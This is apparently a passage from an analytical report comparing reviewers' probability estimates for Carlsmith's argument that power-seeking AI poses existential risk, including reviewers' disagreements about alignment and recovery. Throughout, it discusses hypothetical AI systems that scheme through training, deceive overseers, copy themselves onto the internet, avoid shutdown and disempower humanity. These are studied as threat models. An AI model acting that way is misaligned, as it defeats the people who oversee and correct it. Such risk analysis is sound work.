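About 51 of the 1,000 futures remain, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment reduce the total most, since each removes 60% of the futures that reach it. Raising only these two probabilities to 80% would quadruple the result to about 21%. The final premise, at 95%, removes few futures, so Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment through this chain (5.4%) is almost the same as his probability of catastrophe.

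Carlsmith would add "maybe" one or two percentage points for catastrophes in which AI systems seek power but some premise is false. For example, a misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy might escape from a laboratory. This brings his overall estimate to around 6% or 7%, which still excludes catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking.

### How firm the number is

Carlsmith tested his estimate by substituting low and high probabilities that he could imagine accepting, and the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Fairly ordinary differences of opinion about each premise can produce a range this wide because the estimate multiplies six probabilities together. Six premises at 46% each give about 1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%.

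He also tried drawing the value of each premise at random from a range. This gave a narrower spread of results, because six separate draws will rarely all be low or all be high. But he warns that this method misses some of the connections between premises. Someone who underestimates the difficulty of alignment may also underestimate the difficulty of stopping misaligned systems later, which would make several numbers wrong in the same direction. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

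Two broader doubts made him cautious about the whole argument. It describes a very specific future, and he suspects that most such visions turn out to be wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, though only in a hazy way. To check for framing effects, he also wrote shorter and positively worded versions of the argument, and chose probabilities for them that were consistent with the 5%.

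In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to more than 10%. This is an overall estimate, so the figure to compare it with is the earlier 6% or 7%, not the 5% for the six premises alone. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, and many combinations of changes could have produced the higher total. For example, 80%, 85%, 50%, 70%, 45% and 95% multiply to just over 10%, and each is at most 15 percentage points above his original number.

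## Which premises account for the reviewers' disagreement

Open Philanthropy asked each reviewer to read a draft of Carlsmith's report and fill in a form. Garfinkel's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, includes all the questions. For each stage of the argument, reviewers read a short summary, said whether they found the reasoning persuasive, and gave a rough probability for the premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy wanted only a loose sense of their views, and a footnote explained the probabilities in terms of bets. For example, someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if the event happens.

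The last pages listed Carlsmith's probabilities and asked for the reviewer's overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true. Reviewers could therefore see his numbers when they chose theirs, and some used them. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but disagreed about the other three premises. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a number for incentives, four gave Carlsmith's 80%. The reviewers' answers would probably have differed more if they had not seen Carlsmith's.

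Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers. They include philosophers, such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, and people who work on AI risk, such as Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2).

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave probabilities for a shorter version of the argument, taken from the report's appendix. This version has no incentives premise and combines the last three premises into one, so his second 95% in the table covers everything from high-impact failures to catastrophe.

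| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Headline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% (last three combined) | – | – | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
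| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
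| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Reviewers didn't have to calculate their headline estimates from their premises, but most of those estimates are close to the product of the probabilities they gave the premises. The big exception is Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44%. He reported 65%, partly because he distrusts long chains of premises. Soares got 77% by multiplying and thought the result was a bit too low.

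The highest headline estimate is almost four million times the lowest, mostly because of two reviewers, Thorstad and Anonymous 2. Without them, the estimates range from 0.4% to 77%, a ratio of about 190. Thorstad's estimate is so low because he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other answers, his total would have been 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's. Anonymous 2 may have misread the last premise, which concerns how likely a catastrophe is if humanity has already lost power. Their answer, far below 0.1%, looks more like an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is at all.

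### Taking out the timelines

A reviewer's estimate given feasibility is the probability they assign to catastrophe if people can build APS systems by 2070. It equals the product of their answers divided by their answer on timelines.

| Reviewer | Headline estimate | Estimate given feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | >77% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 57% |
| Lifland | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 2% | 17% |
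| Levinstein | 12% | 15% |
| Nanda | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 8% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 6% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2% | 2.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | <0.001% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Kokotajlo's figure is lower than his headline estimate only because it is calculated from the probabilities he gives his premises. Dividing his headline estimate by the 77% he gives the timelines premise would produce 84%.

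Wallace's position relative to the other reviewers changes the most if we assume APS systems will be feasible by 2070. His headline estimate of 2% is less than half of Carlsmith's 5%, mainly because he gives feasibility by that date only a 10% chance. If the systems are feasible, his probability of catastrophe is 17%, about twice Carlsmith's. With Carlsmith's timelines, he would have reported about 11%. Wallace didn't answer the last premise, so these figures treat it as certain. Using Carlsmith's 95% would only lower the 17% to 16%.

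Wallace is more optimistic than Carlsmith about alignment. He suspects that nobody will work out how to build APS systems without also learning a good deal about their goals. He is more pessimistic about the next two premises, to which he assigns 95% and 75%, compared with Carlsmith's 65% and 40%.

Anonymous 1 also reported 2%, but for nearly the opposite reasons. This reviewer is 90% confident that APS systems will be feasible but gives only a 10% chance that misaligned ones will do a trillion dollars of damage. Although the two overall estimates match, Wallace considers catastrophe about seven times as likely as Anonymous 1 does if the systems can be built.

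The reviewers' estimates still differ widely without the timelines premise. Excluding Thorstad and Anonymous 2 again, the highest estimate is 67 times the lowest, down from about 190 times.

### Splitting the variance

Lifland's answers to the premises multiply to 30% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of about 74. Lifland's answer is five times Garfinkel's on alignment difficulty, 2.7 times on disempowerment, 2.2 times on timelines, 1.8 times on high-impact failures, 1.3 times on catastrophe and 1.1 times on incentives. Because these ratios multiply to 74, each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 74. Alignment difficulty accounts for 37% of the gap and timelines for 18%.

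The same idea extends to a group through the variance, a standard measure of spread. The logarithm of a person's total is the sum of the logarithms of their six answers, and a premise's share of the variance is:

share = Cov(log of the premise, log of the total) / Var(log of the total)

Cov is covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A premise gets a large share if people disagree about it a lot and the people who rate it highly also have high totals. The six shares add up to 100%. Without the logarithms, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates would dominate the result, and the difference between 0.4% and 4% would barely affect it.

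The shares below were calculated for this report from the published answers and are not findings by Carlsmith or Open Philanthropy. The first column covers the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave a number for every premise, and the second adds Thorstad.

| Premise | Eight reviewers | With Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 48% |
| Timelines | 20% | 1% |
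| High-impact failures | 17% | 6% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 0% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% |

No single premise explains the disagreement among the eight reviewers. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for half of it, and timelines for a fifth. When Thorstad is added, the calculation mainly measures how he differs from everyone else, so the two premises to which he gave his lowest answers account for 84% of the variance. The first column, which excludes him, better describes the usual disagreement.

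These shares describe only eight reviewers, and removing one can change them a lot. Without Garfinkel, the share for alignment difficulty falls from 25% to 12%. Without Anonymous 1, the share for high-impact failures falls from 17% to 11%. The share for timelines is steadier, staying between 15% and 23% whichever reviewer is removed. The share for incentives also stays small, though it is small partly because some reviewers copied Carlsmith's 80%.

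Soares and Wallace aren't among the eight because neither gave six numbers. A coarser split can include them if it combines incentives with alignment difficulty, combines the last three premises, and again treats Wallace's missing answer as 100%. For these ten reviewers, timelines account for 25% of the variance, incentives and alignment difficulty for 29%, and the last three premises for 46%. The share for timelines is higher than among the eight mainly because Wallace gave that premise only 10%.

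On either calculation, at least three-quarters of the disagreement is about what happens once people can build the systems. Some of that may arise because reviewers who used the same definition of an APS system didn't always picture the same machines.

The reviewers' answers on different premises are also correlated. Kokotajlo and Lifland are above the group's average on all six premises, and Garfinkel is below it on all except incentives. This correlation accounts for slightly more than half of the variance among the eight reviewers. The formula divides this shared variance equally between the premises involved, but that variance may have a common cause, such as general confidence in society's ability to deal with new technology. If only each premise's own variation counted, high-impact failures would have the largest share, 36%, mostly because Anonymous 1 gave that premise 10%.

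The shares also partly depend on Open Philanthropy's choice of pessimists and optimists, so they don't measure how opinion divides among experts in general.

### Why they disagree about alignment

Garfinkel calls alignment difficulty his most important disagreement with Carlsmith, and he gives that premise a probability of 15%. He accepts that most possible objectives would favour gaining power, but doubts that this is much evidence about the objectives developers would actually produce, because a system could be misaligned in one respect and still strongly dislike seizing power.

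He imagines a system that learns from human feedback to avoid violence and to stay away from a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training environment has many opportunities for violence but only one such door. In a new building, the system goes through fire exits because it learned to avoid one particular door rather than every door of that kind. It still refuses to hurt anyone, so it is misaligned but not dangerous. Carlsmith concedes in his reply that failing to learn a rule about fire exits wouldn't obviously give a system a reason to seek power.

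Garfinkel similarly argues that how useful an action is to a machine is a poor guide to how hard it is to train the action away. The example is a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on gives the car vastly more options, so nearly every objective about where the car should go favours doing so. But a trainer who wants the engine off only has to penalise the car for turning it on, and this would be no harder if the car had a thousand more speeds.

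Real systems would have many more ways to misbehave than a toy car, and trainers couldn't penalise all of them in advance. Garfinkel considers this objection but thinks a system that had consistently met with disapproval for any kind of coercion would have to generalise extraordinarily badly to try to conquer the world. He compares making a plane that is very unlikely to crash, which takes a lot of work, with making trousers that are very unlikely to explode, which takes no special effort because no sensible way of making them leads to explosions. He regards it as an open question which of these a safe AI system resembles.

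Carlsmith likes the comparison, and one of his main reasons for optimism is that developers might be able to train systems to dislike power-seeking. But he worries more about developers rewarding good behaviour that a system has chosen for bad reasons than about them rewarding visibly bad behaviour. For example, a system built to learn science might work out that hurting people now would get it shut down, and that it should wait until nobody can stop it. It would behave perfectly in training, and each reward would reinforce its scheming too. Carlsmith says he would feel a lot better if he knew this would never happen. Disagreement about whether it would is probably the main reason for the gap between 15% and 40%, and neither man had direct evidence about systems advanced enough to settle it.

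Soares gives 95%. He thinks that making an AI system fully defer to humans would require a mastery of its internal workings that researchers are far from having. He also expects society to respond so incompetently that it could fail even if alignment weren't especially hard.

Thorstad's 0.1% is much harder to explain. In his review, he wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. His later paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to attempts to prove this mathematically and concentrates on two models, one of them by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. If the challenges succeed, they remove one reason to expect power-seeking. That would support a lower estimate than Soares's, but it wouldn't justify one as low as 0.1%.

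### Why they disagree about recovery

The reviewers disagree about whether people could stop misaligned systems that had already done great harm. Aschenbrenner says they probably could, and he gives the disempowerment premise 20%. He argues that society already contains powerful agents with bad objectives, including companies and governments, and that competition keeps them in check. An APS system would appear in a world full of other AI, some of it built for cyber-defence. It would also need computing hardware, and governments could stop chip shipments or bomb data centres. He adds that societies tend to be too cautious with new technology, pointing to the suspension of a Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

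In his reply, Carlsmith again points out that chimpanzees have little power however much humans compete with one another. Similarly, several powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks for a different website, might hold one another in check for ever while people lost all influence. Unless humans can build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, he expects defences such as control over computing hardware to be temporary at best, because the misaligned systems will keep improving. Aschenbrenner would need to explain why the defenders' tools would keep up, but his examples are mostly of humans restraining other humans.

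Soares's review centres on a different danger, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage, such as the ability to design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. He thinks the main obstacle to building them is the quality of thinking required, and that this kind of ability arrives abruptly, since someone who has worked out 90% of the design can't do 90% of the damage. If so, few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of harm and still weak enough to stop. Carlsmith objects that early planes flew only hundreds of feet and improved gradually. He is more convinced by Soares's example that 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't.

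These reviewers are judging the whole course of events after deployment, and they don't always divide it the way the fourth and fifth premises do. Anonymous 1 expects warning shots and feedback to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, so gives 10% to high-impact failures and 90% to disempowerment if they happen. Aschenbrenner expects such a disaster but thinks people would recover, and gives 65% and 20%. Their estimates for each premise differ sharply, but the products are 9% and 13%, so they nearly agree about the chance that deployed systems end up disempowering humanity.

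Garfinkel found these two premises hard to judge separately because a trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows growth, some much more alarming than others. He would have preferred to skip the fourth premise and estimate disempowerment directly. If Carlsmith had combined the two, the new premise would account for 42% of the variance among the eight reviewers, and disagreement about recovery would look far more important than disagreement about alignment. The number of premises devoted to a subject therefore affects how the disagreement appears, even if the reviewers' views stay the same.

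The last premise has a similar problem. Aschenbrenner thinks that an AI system with terrible goals would meet fierce resistance, so most systems that do take over will have subtle faults. For example, one might maximise economic output and merely neglect opera. He also thinks AI systems might end up with better values than humans, and he puts the probability of catastrophe after a takeover at only 50%. Carlsmith doubts that a world run to maximise output would be good for people, and he expects most disempowerment to happen because humans couldn't prevent it.

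Aschenbrenner says he mostly left milder takeovers out of his 20% for disempowerment, and that he would have given catastrophe a lower probability if he had counted them. His probabilities for the two premises therefore depend on each other, and neither is directly comparable with Carlsmith's. The same takeovers might also have lowered both probabilities, which would make his total too low.

### Timelines and danger are connected

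Aschenbrenner himself calculates the result with both sets of timelines, getting 0.5% with his own and 1.3% with Carlsmith's. But timelines also affect his later answers. He expects dangerous APS systems to come well after other very capable AI, which would give people experience and tools for dealing with them, and he calls this an important part of his optimism about alignment. Replacing his 25% timelines estimate with Carlsmith's 65% leaves those later answers unchanged, though someone who expected APS systems sooner might be less optimistic.

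Soares, at the other extreme, also connects timelines to danger. Most of the chance of survival he allows comes from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects, and he told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. His 90% is his estimate of the danger from APS systems that arrive by 2070, and it does not apply to later ones. A calculation that treats timelines as a separate factor understates how much they matter to both men's estimates.

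The answers about timelines are also the most likely to have changed. Most reviewers answered in 2021, and only Levinstein's review appeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Wallace's answer could change the most. If he raised it from 10% to 90% and changed nothing else, his headline estimate would go from 2% to about 15%.

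## Where reviewers read the system class differently

Open Philanthropy's form gave reviewers a one-sentence definition of each APS property and asked whether they objected to it. Their comments show that some used the words for different systems, a disagreement that a clearer definition would remove. It would not remove the disagreements of reviewers who accepted the definition but differed about what follows from it, such as whether a machine that plans will seek power, or about facts, such as how hard these machines are to build.

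### Soares's broader class

Soares says he uses his own concept of AI systems worth worrying about throughout his review, instead of adapting his thinking to Carlsmith's APS definition. His concept roughly covers AI systems that can carry out chains of thought long and deep enough to reach what he calls "the Scary Stuff", such as designs for microscopic killing machines. He leaves out emulated human brains and genetically enhanced people because he is thinking of alien minds. He calls his concept broader than Carlsmith's and warns that some of their apparent disagreement may come from this difference.

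His system class is broader because he gives little weight to strategic awareness and sets a lower bar for agentic planning. He expects that AI systems likely to kill everyone will probably be strategically aware. But if humanity gets through the dangerous period by using AI successfully, he thinks the odds are about even that those helpful systems will be strategically aware.

Soares's class is more demanding than Carlsmith's on capability, though. An APS system might be only slightly better than the best human hackers, while the systems Soares worries about can end civilisation. Carlsmith seems to have noticed this, because he said he was open to betting against Soares's 85% for timelines if it referred to a single system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology.

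Using a different class could have changed Soares's numbers, but not by enough to explain why they are so high. Suppose his total of 77% is right and APS systems are easier to build than the systems he had in mind. His timelines answer for APS systems should then be above 85%, and his estimate of catastrophe given feasibility should be below 90%. Even if he were certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the second estimate would fall only to 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 8%. Some of Soares's catastrophes might also involve systems without strategic awareness, which fall outside Carlsmith's class. But he expects the lethal systems to have strategic awareness, so excluding the others shouldn't lower his total much.

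Soares suspects the switch affected his answer about what happens after deployment, because he was picturing scarier systems than Carlsmith was. He doesn't say what he would have answered for Carlsmith's class of systems. Most of the gap between their estimates must come from their disagreements about alignment and how competently society will respond.

### What counts as planning

Soares also suspected that Carlsmith believed in a kind of advanced AI that isn't an agentic planner and would cause different kinds of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that an obedient system can be an agentic planner. A perfect butler plans in pursuit of objectives and understands the world he is planning in, and a perfect AI personal assistant would do the same. An assistant that always deferred to its user could therefore still be an APS system.

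The definition of the system class affects where a reviewer should record optimism about obedient AI. Carlsmith regards Christiano's research as an attempt to build aligned APS systems, so hopes for its success belong under alignment difficulty and don't affect his answers on timelines or incentives. A reviewer who thought "agentic" meant wilful might instead lower the probability of the incentives premise, then count the same optimism again under alignment.

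Carlsmith does want to exclude systems whose planning is too brittle or too limited to one subject to respond to opportunities for power. He calls them "sphexish", after a wasp known for rigid behaviour that looks purposeful. His example is the researcher Eric Drexler's vision of a future built on many separate AI services.

Soares doubts that systems like these could do the most difficult engineering. His example is designing a protein factory. A model trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme will spend most of its effort on atoms in the middle, although the engineer may care only about a few at the site where the enzyme reacts. A system that must produce a working design has to concentrate on what matters for the goal. Soares thinks asking for a working plan without this kind of thinking is like asking someone to draw an accurate picture of a maze without looking at it.

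Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he asks whether the planning that engineering requires is the kind that leads to power-seeking. Squirrels store nuts for the winter but don't take other steps that might help them survive it. He also imagines a system whose only aim is to produce, in one attempt, a design that a second system will rate highly. Building that design might change the world, but the first system wouldn't have shaped it to help with a takeover.

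They disagree partly about the word "planning", but mainly about the factual question of what kind of thinking difficult engineering requires. This disagreement should matter most for the incentives premise. If Soares is right, nobody can do the most valuable work without planners, and when he quickly assigned numbers to all six premises, he gave that one 100%. But replacing the 80% in Carlsmith's estimate with 100% would raise Carlsmith's total by only a quarter.

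Garfinkel has yet another concept of planning. In his *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he says the APS class is a large improvement on "transformative AI" and "AGI", but he wants to know what planning adds to the danger. He thinks of planning as a way to improve a system's policy, the rule that turns its inputs into actions, by testing actions in an internal simulation. In principle, a system could learn from experience anything it can learn this way. For example, a chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without planning. So Garfinkel doesn't think a system that plans has to behave more like an agent than one that can't plan.

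Carlsmith cares about whether a system chooses its actions in a particular case by predicting their effects, however it came to work that way. The two concepts lead to different conclusions about a trained neural network that passes information in only one direction. Garfinkel can't see how such a network could plan, because its policy no longer changes. Carlsmith thinks it could simulate several actions and choose the best, which is all he means by planning. He also finds it hard to see how a system without this ability could land on an unfamiliar planet and quickly work out how to build a car from the materials there.

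Carlsmith and Garfinkel define the system class differently, yet both gave 80% for incentives. Carlsmith relies mainly on the usefulness of planning, while Garfinkel points to the methods available to developers, who often can't give a system enough real experience and will need to let it practise in simulations.

The difference may have had more effect on alignment difficulty, which Garfinkel put at 15%. He thinks planning might be dangerous mainly because it can hide what a system is learning. A Bond villain who had to learn world conquest by trial and error would probably get caught early. Developers would similarly notice a system's clumsy attempts at violence and penalise them, but they might miss a system rehearsing violence inside a simulation they can't read. Garfinkel says his view of planning may help explain why some of Carlsmith's arguments persuade him less. But he is unsure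 how much danger planning adds and doesn't put a number on it, so we can't tell from his review how much of the gap between his 15% and Carlsmith's 40% comes from this.

### Proposals to redraw the class

Garfinkel suggests replacing Carlsmith's properties with a single test of whether a system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith likes the related idea that developers may need to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to. But he points out that the new test would exclude systems that would have been powerful in 2021 but can't gain much power in a future with stronger defences, and he wants to keep those. It would also include systems that can generate plans for gaining power without using their planning abilities to pursue objectives, which he wants to leave out.

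Garfinkel's more important suggestion is that Carlsmith might focus on unified systems and exclude loose networks of thousands of models from the definition. Work on the International Space Station has taken thousands of people and many pieces of software, because no single person could have done it all. Garfinkel expects AI systems that automate this kind of work to be fairly modular too. If they became misaligned, the cause might be how people had connected the models rather than how any one model was trained. Institutions would then be a better comparison than human psychology, and keeping people involved in decisions would be a more promising safeguard.

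Carlsmith agrees that the situation would be more hopeful if power-seeking emerged only from the combination of many parts. He compares such a network to Google, which is an agent in some sense, though nobody could predict its behavior well by treating it as an enormous person. But he thinks his argument can still apply to modular AI, because dividing a system into parts helps only if people can then understand or control it better. If developers still need machine learning for basic cognitive tasks, much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the parts, where developers can't easily follow it.

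Excluding modular systems would mostly shift Garfinkel's optimism from the later premises to those about feasibility and incentives. His total estimate should stay about the same once he adds any danger from modular systems. Both men say they are unsure whether modular systems are easier to control.

### Aschenbrenner's narrower condition

In his *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner says that much or most of the argument depends on strategic awareness. He takes strategic awareness to involve long-range planning, which he thinks is much harder to achieve than a human-level language model. He therefore puts the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 25%, much lower than his probability for very powerful AI in general.

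Carlsmith's written definition is less demanding, because it allows short-term objectives and requires only a roughly human understanding of what power would do. But in his reply he says that he too is forecasting something more advanced than a human-level language model, so the two men may have had more similar systems in mind than the definition suggests.

Aschenbrenner calculates 1.3% by combining Carlsmith's 65% with his own other answers, which assumes that he and Carlsmith mean the same systems and disagree only about when people will be able to build them. If his own 25% is low because he pictured a stricter class, this substitution is a mistake. Widening the class shouldn't change his total of 0.5%, so his estimate given feasibility should fall from 2% to about 0.8%. He doesn't give a figure for very powerful AI in general, which would help to show whether he pictured a stricter class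 or expects the same systems later.

A stricter reading of the system class can't explain why Aschenbrenner is less worried than Carlsmith. Someone who pictures only the more sophisticated planners should, other things being equal, consider them more dangerous, yet Aschenbrenner's estimate given feasibility is only about a quarter of Carlsmith's. If he does read the definition more strictly, the two may disagree more than their estimates show.

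He is optimistic mainly because he thinks disaster requires much more than misaligned APS systems. He believes it would also take either long-lasting, coordinated deception or "foom", a sudden growth in capability that puts one system far ahead of everything else. He thinks humanity would be doomed if somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in today's world, but he expects such a system to appear among many other capable ones that could resist it.

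Deception could get around that resistance, but he finds the scenario implausible. The systems would have to behave well through extensive testing and then years of use, while people gradually gave them control of even rival armed forces, before turning on humanity together. The United States would have every reason to make sure its military AI would fight China's, and any system that revealed its deception too early would alert people to the danger.

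Carlsmith answers that neither foom nor a conspiracy is necessary, and he separates widespread misalignment, widespread deception and active collaboration, which Aschenbrenner combines. Many systems could be misaligned at once because nobody had worked out how to align them, even if the systems never communicated. In that case he would expect a lot of deception, but not a joint plan from the beginning. The systems would take much of their power without anyone giving it to them. One might copy itself onto the internet and start making money, while another might persuade a company to follow its instructions. People might fail to reverse such losses and come to treat them as another background problem.

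He also doubts that setting one misaligned system against another would be easy. People would have to control the defender well enough to be happy with how it fought, which is close to the original alignment problem. They would also be tempted to give it more resources and independence to help it win.

This dispute is about fact, and it mainly affects the disempowerment premise, to which Aschenbrenner gives 20%. He and Carlsmith both give 40% for alignment difficulty, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner says the vast majority of that 40% stands for subtle misalignment and very little for decades of scheming, while Carlsmith doesn't accept those as the main categories. A table of their answers shows agreement on that premise and disagreement only on later ones.

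Aschenbrenner says that technical research on how likely correlated deception and foom are could substantially change his estimate. Rewording the APS definition would not change it substantially.

### Doubts that barely show in the numbers

Lifland wanted Carlsmith to explain strategic awareness more clearly, but he gave the same 65% for timelines as Carlsmith, so if he pictured different systems, it didn't visibly affect that estimate. He mentions that AI outside the APS class might do alignment research or help police dangerous APS systems, so he, like Aschenbrenner, thinks fairly capable systems can fall outside the class. Yet his estimate given feasibility is 46% and Aschenbrenner's is 2%, so this shared reading of the class can't explain much of their disagreement.

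Anonymous 2 had reservations about the definition of an APS system but still put the timelines premise above 99%, though the answer is ambiguous and may have meant above 0.99%. If the reviewer did mean 99%, one explanation is that they read the class loosely enough to include systems people could already build or nearly build. Someone who read it that way would also expect the average system in the class to be less dangerous. But Anonymous 2 gave high-impact failures more than 80%, so the reviewer can't have considered the systems harmless. The very low overall estimate comes from the last two premises, one of which the reviewer may have misread. The review doesn't show whether doubts about the definition affected any of the answers.

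### From planning to power-seeking

Wallace suspects that people can't build APS systems without learning a good deal about the systems' goals, which is a claim about technology, not about the definition. He also doubts that people will teach machines goals by a method as crude as training data. These views would help explain his 30% for alignment difficulty, and perhaps also his 10% for timelines, since a machine that requires such understanding should take longer to build.

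If he is wrong about this, his answers on timelines and alignment difficulty should both change. If people had built the systems by training them on data, he would lose one of his reasons for optimism about alignment. With 90% for timelines and Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his headline estimate would be about 21%, compared with 15% if only his timelines answer changed.

Garfinkel worries that the word "objectives" makes readers imagine single-minded machines bent on changing the world. He describes a couch potato who plays video games most of the day, occasionally runs errands, and thinks about going to the gym but stays in. This person plans and understands what power is, yet isn't the sort of agent that "strategically aware agentic planner" brings to mind. If developers think they must balance a system's objectives to make it harmless, the job sounds like strapping thousands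 of rockets to an object and arranging them so that it doesn't move. Garfinkel doesn't think couch potatoes need such a delicate balance to be harmless.

Carlsmith agrees that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, but argues that he would still do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. A superintelligent couch potato might gain many kinds of power with as little effort. But Carlsmith concedes that some people are brilliant at science or engineering and still behave much like couch potatoes. The two men agree on which systems are in the class but disagree about how much one can infer about a system's behaviour from the definition, and this affects alignment difficulty.

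Thorstad takes the same doubt much further. His review asked for more clarity about planning and strategic awareness, but he gave 75% for timelines, more than Carlsmith did, so he accepts that people will probably be able to build APS systems. He gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty because he doubts that such systems would have much tendency to seek power.

### Thorstad's argument about instrumental convergence

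Thorstad (2026) argues for this doubt much more fully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He first separates claims that writers often combine. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the further claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power. He says the argument for existential risk requires a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that these agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

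Goal Realization doesn't establish either of the other claims, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI system that wanted power could likewise have other goals that stopped it from harming people.

He also doesn't think it is enough to show that AI systems will be misaligned. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

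The experiments that researchers usually cite involve much smaller faults in much simpler systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they contain so much information about what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o's reply was that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

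Thorstad then turns to a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each one, and they define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can get starting from there. E averages over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

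Turner and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling rewards among the states. They also show that choosing the larger set of options tends to be optimal. Shutdown leaves an agent with no further options, so the shutdown state scores low on power.

As a simplified example, suppose a very patient agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a third of the arrangements, so the agent does better by entering the room in the other two-thirds. If the room had 99 states and every reward were different, shutdown would be best in 1% of the arrangements.

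Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. "Power" in the theorem means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would also value that ability.

He then replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there, so developers might make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that its states are all much the same, then counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown.

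Thorstad's last objection is that agents don't get their values by shuffling. In his example, he could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour one of the crimes, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal. Training similarly pushes AI systems towards some values and away from others. This is the most damaging objection, because we can't use a theorem about every possible arrangement of rewards to predict which ones training will produce.

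The best reply to Thorstad is a worry Carlsmith raised years earlier, in his comments on Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and it doesn't use the theorem. He worried that a system might scheme if power would serve its objective. A system needs to understand people's moral expectations to scheme successfully, so such understanding is little comfort. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model can recognise a decent response, but a scheming system could give the same answer. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans.

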